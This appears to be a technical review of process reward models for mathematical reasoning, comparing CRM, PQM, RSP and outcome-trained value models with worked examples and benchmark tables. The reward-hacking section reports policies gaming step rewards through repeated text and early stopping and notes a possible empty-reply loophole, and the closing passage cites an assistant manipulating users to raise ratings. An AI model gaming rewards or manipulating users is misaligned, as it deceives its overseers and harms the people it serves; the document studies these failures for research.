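For a solution with a right answer, the training loss is −log S(T). For one with a wrong answer, the loss combines −log(1 − S(T)), which lowers the final prediction, with −log Pr(z), which teaches the model where the solution went wrong. The labels for z come from the Math-Shepherd dataset, so they mark the first step from which sampled continuations failed.

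Here is a four-step solution that makes a mistake and corrects it, with invented values of h:

| Step | h(t) | S(t) | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pens cost 4 × 3 dollars | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 4 × 3 = 14 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| Wait, 4 × 3 is 12 | 0.05 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| 20 − 12 = 8, so the answer is 8 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.05 |

Each factor is at most 1, so S(t) can never rise. This solution reaches the right answer with a final score of 0.18. False alarms also have a permanent effect. If the model wrongly gives a sound first step h = 0.5, the score can't exceed 0.5 at any later step.

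A score that can only fall isn't an estimate of value. The value of a prefix is the average value after the next step, over the steps the policy might write, so if some steps lower it, others must raise it. S also starts at 1 however hard the problem is. The paper's description of log S(t) as the log-likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer is accurate only at the last step.

The training loss makes this worse. The corrected solution has a right answer, so its loss is −log S(T), which training can reduce only by pushing all four values of h towards 0, including the one for "4 × 3 = 14". The same happens with solution B, where two mistakes cancel. Since the score can't recover after an error, the model has to learn to keep h low for errors that often still lead to a right answer.

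### CRM in selection and search

The study compared CRM with several alternatives trained on the same data and base models. One alternative, PQM, learns to rank the steps within a solution by their value. The table gives Best-of-N accuracy on MATH500. It also covers beam search with 100 samples. Beam search repeatedly extends several partial solutions and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Gaokao 2023 is a set of Chinese university entrance exam problems.

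| Reward model | Best-of-8 | Best-of-128 | Beam search, MATH500 | Beam search, Gaokao 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome model | 51.6% | 49.2% | 60.7% | 43.7% |
| Ordinary step classifier | 54.2% | 54.6% | 60.1% | 43.8% |
| PQM | 53.2% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 43.3% |
| CRM | 53.0% | 56.6% | 64.1% | 48.4% |

CRM leads PQM by only four problems out of 500 on Best-of-128, and with eight samples it is slightly behind. Its gains in beam search are larger, as expected if predicting the outcome mainly helps with partial solutions. But these gains depend on the base model. With reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, PQM is slightly ahead on MATH500 (41.3% to 41.0%).

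CRM's scores should also be comparable across problems. To test this, *Linking Process to Outcome* pooled solutions to different questions and measured how well the scores ranked the correct ones highest. On MATH500, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.801 for CRM and 0.781 for the ordinary classifier. On GSM-Plus, the two were almost equal (0.850 and 0.845). CRM also beat the ordinary classifier by 2 to 6 points on Best-of-64 in five other subjects, including biology and history.

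Without the labels for z, CRM learns only from final answers, and its Best-of-128 accuracy falls from 56.6% to 38.2%, below both the plain outcome model and a majority vote (44.8%). Accuracy also drops as the number of samples grows, from 47.0% with eight samples to 38.2% with 128. Labeling a tenth of the data raises Best-of-128 accuracy to 47.6%. The paper presents this partial recovery as evidence of data efficiency, but it also shows that CRM's formula helps little without some information about where solutions go wrong.

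### Resistance to reward hacking

The study then used each reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These are average accuracies over six benchmarks, and over the three that remain without the small AIME and AMC sets:

| Reward | All six | Without AIME and AMC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary step classifier | 36.9% | 46.8% |
| PURE | 42.2% | 47.8% |
| Checked answers | 43.7% | 50.9% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 52.4% |
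| PURE and checked answers | 46.7% | 54.6% |
| CRM and checked answers | 49.7% | 55.2% |

CRM did better without checked answers than the method that used them, which is impressive, but most of its lead comes from the small test sets. It solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems alone and only 10 when combined with checked answers, so those results are noisy.

With the ordinary classifier and PQM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the solutions filled with repeated text. One policy started working out the sum of an arithmetic sequence, then repeated the same half-sentence over and over.

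The sign of the reward explains part of the difference. The study credits each step with the sum of later rewards, as did the PURE runs that collapsed. Ordinary scores are positive, so 30 repeated lines that each score 0.9 total 27, while a correct four-step solution totals at most 4. CRM's rewards are never above zero, so repetition can't raise the total.

But taking the logarithm of the ordinary classifier's scores also makes every reward zero or negative, and that run failed too. Its solutions became very short, and its MATH500 accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 77.8% for CRM. A likely reason is that an ordinary classifier penalises the same error repeatedly by giving every later step a low score. Each further step then lowers the policy's total reward, so the policy does better by stopping early. CRM can penalise the error once, as in the worked example, where the penalty for each of the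 two later steps is only 0.05.

CRM still has a loophole. A reply consisting only of "Let's solve this step by step" should earn close to 0, the highest possible reward, because that sentence doesn't ruin a solution. CRM's published training curves show no collapse into empty replies, but the reward doesn't rule it out.

The paper also justifies its reward with a theorem about potential-based shaping, under which adding the change in some quantity to the reward at each step leaves the best policy the same. For solutions of finite length, this requires the quantity to end at a fixed value. Log S ends at a different value for each solution, and without checked answers there is no other reward, so training maximises the model's own prediction of success. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent training from favouring wrong solutions if that prediction is wrong.

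### Reasoning State Propagation

Models often notice and fix their own mistakes, and CRM has no way to represent this. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, adds one. Its method, RSP, gives each step a break probability α, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability β, that it fixes or replaces an earlier error. The probability that the reasoning is currently sound is

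p(t) = p(t − 1) × (1 − α(t)) + (1 − p(t − 1)) × β(t)

If β is always 0, this reduces to CRM's product. The next table uses the earlier values of h as the break probabilities and 0, 0, 0.90 and 0.10 as the repair probabilities. The value estimates are also invented.

| Step | CRM | RSP | Value estimator | Perfect step classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pens cost 4 × 3 dollars | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 |
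| 4 × 3 = 14 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Wait, 4 × 3 is 12 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 20 − 12 = 8, so the answer is 8 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 |

The step classifier's zeros follow the prefix convention, under which an error still counts after the model corrects it. RSP instead depends on whether any error remains unresolved, which seems more sensible for a model that backtracks.

RSP learns from human step labels wherever they exist and from outcome labels at the last step only. The researchers used a fifth of PRM800K and drew three outcome-labelled solutions for each human-labelled one. They trained several alternatives from the same 4-billion-parameter model:

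| Training | Beam search | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step labels, ordinary classifier | 56.6% | 69.1% | 59.0% | 56.6 |
| Outcome label copied to every step | 70.0% | 73.9% | 62.9% | 37.6 |
| Both kinds, ordinary classifier | 69.3% | 73.6% | 63.1% | 61.5 |
| Both kinds, CRM | 61.8% | 73.4% | 61.1% | 46.3 |
| Both kinds, RSP | 72.2% | 74.4% | 65.4% | 65.8 |

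(Beam search is the average for MATH500 and Gaokao, with eight continuations for each partial solution.)

The first two rows are the clearest evidence in this debate. The model trained only on outcomes is 13 points better at guiding a search but 19 points worse at finding the first error. The labels may not be the only cause of these differences, because the step-labelled and outcome-labelled solutions come from different datasets. The Best-of-N comparison is less fair because it ranks solutions by their last score, which favors models trained to predict the answer.

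Outcome labels can still help with finding errors. Adding them to RSP raised its ProcessBench F1 from 58.3 to 65.8. RSP trained on outcome labels alone reached 56.2, far above the 37.6 of the model that copies the outcome label to every step. Copying the label marks the valid opening lines of every failed solution as wrong, while RSP leaves the model to work out where the failure began. (These outcome labels were cleaner than usual. A large outcome model had ranked the solutions, and the dataset's developers kept only high-confidence examples, which should remove some right answers with bad reasoning.)

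The ability to recover matters less than one would expect from the design. Fixing β at 0 lowered beam search accuracy by 3.3 points and ProcessBench F1 by only 1.3, to 64.5. CRM, which also can't recover, had an F1 of 46.3, so most of its deficit must come from something else, perhaps its loss function or how it processes each step.

RSP's scores also depend only weakly on the previous score. The formula rearranges to p(t) = β + κ·p(t − 1), where κ = 1 − α − β, and the median κ in the trained model is 0.09. At a typical step, raising the previous score by 0.5 raises the next by less than 0.05. The model evidently scores most prefixes from scratch, as an ordinary classifier does. But blocking the outcome signal from reaching earlier steps lowered beam search performance by 6.7 points, so the chain does help in training.

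The reinforcement learning result is more fragile. The step scores were used only when all eight solutions to a problem were wrong. Otherwise, the reward came from checked answers. RSP averaged 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for checked answers alone, but the entire gain came from AIME. Across the other five benchmarks, RSP was slightly behind.

### Learning about steps from final answers

The idea that outcome labels can teach a model about steps goes back to Uesato and colleagues, whose outcome model agreed with human step labels more often than with its own training labels. They also measured the share of solutions with right answers that contained a wrong step. It was 11.4% when a majority vote chose the answer, 4.4% when the outcome model chose the solution and 3.5% when a step classifier did. The drop from 11.4% to 4.4% supports the idea, because a model that checked only final answers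 would have no preference among solutions with the same answer and should have left the share about the same.

The effect carried over to training. Policies trained directly on final answers made reasoning errors in 12.4% of their right-answer solutions, compared with 5.5% for policies trained on the outcome model's scores. These rates come from 200 solutions per model, and the annotators often disagreed. Counting only errors that both annotators marked would lower the 4.4% rate to 0.6%, while counting errors that either annotator marked would raise it to 8.3%. The step classifier also started from the outcome model's weights, which may be one reason the two performed so similarly.

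The problems were easy, but later models show some of the same ability on harder ones. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome model, on ProcessBench. It scored 38.9, higher than seven of the eleven step classifiers in their comparison, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-1.5B. It is also about ten times the size of most of them, so size, and not only the type of training label, could partly explain the higher score.

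The outcome model also makes different mistakes. It accepts only 46% to 58% of sound solutions, depending on the subset, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B accepts 98.4% of sound solutions from GSM8K and finds only 24.2% of the errors. The outcome model's score is too high to come from rejecting steps at random. A random grader that accepted about half of all sound seven-step solutions would correctly locate an error at step three only 7% of the time, but the outcome model must locate roughly 30% of errors to reach its F1 of 38.9.

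*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (April 2026) tries to bring out this ability in training. An ordinary outcome model learns only from its final score on a response, so its earlier scores are mostly noise. The paper adds penalties on the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and between neighbouring scores. The prediction that minimises a squared error is the average, so each score should approach the expected final score given the text so far. In reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the model could then replace the separate value model that the standard method trains, and this replacement cut peak memory use by 27%.

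An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on mathematics, without any step labels, scored 44.9 on ProcessBench. That is slightly above Skywork-PRM-7B but well below the classifier trained on PRM800K's human labels. However, the rule for flagging a step and its threshold were chosen based on results on the GSM8K subset. On the other three subsets, the model averages 36.9, slightly below the 37.8 of one version of ImplicitPRM, an earlier outcome-trained method. The same model trained on general preference data scored only 23.7 overall, so its score depends heavily on the training problems.

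Its rule checks for a sudden fall in the score, which is sensible for a value estimate. In one example, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 where 8 belongs. The score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as correct numbers follow. Looking for drops would reveal this mistake, which a reader could miss by seeing only the final score.

### When the reasoning itself has to be right

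Looking for drops in the score catches an error only if the error lowers the chance of success, so it misses skipped justifications and slips that the policy nearly always repairs. The paper says its scores do not measure "intrinsic prefix quality".

Lucky errors are a harder case. Solution B's first line, "4 × 3 = 14", should lower an RSP score, and its second, "20 − 14 = 8", is another mistake. But because the final answer is right, the outcome label marks the reasoning as sound at the end. If the model still detects the first error, it can fit that label only by treating the second mistake as a repair. CRM's loss treats every step of solution B as harmless. This could matter a great deal on hard problems, where right answers often come with a wrong step.

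None of this matters to someone who only wants the answer. If a partial solution contains an error that the policy will almost certainly fix, it is right to continue, and a strict step classifier would discard the solution for no benefit. But a student learning from the solution, or a mathematician relying on a proof, needs every step to be correct.

Uesato's team expected the two aims to diverge more outside mathematics, where a bad step can improve the measured outcome. In their example, an assistant rated on user satisfaction could raise its ratings by manipulating users into preferences that are easier to satisfy. A reward model that accurately predicted those ratings would give the manipulative step a high score.
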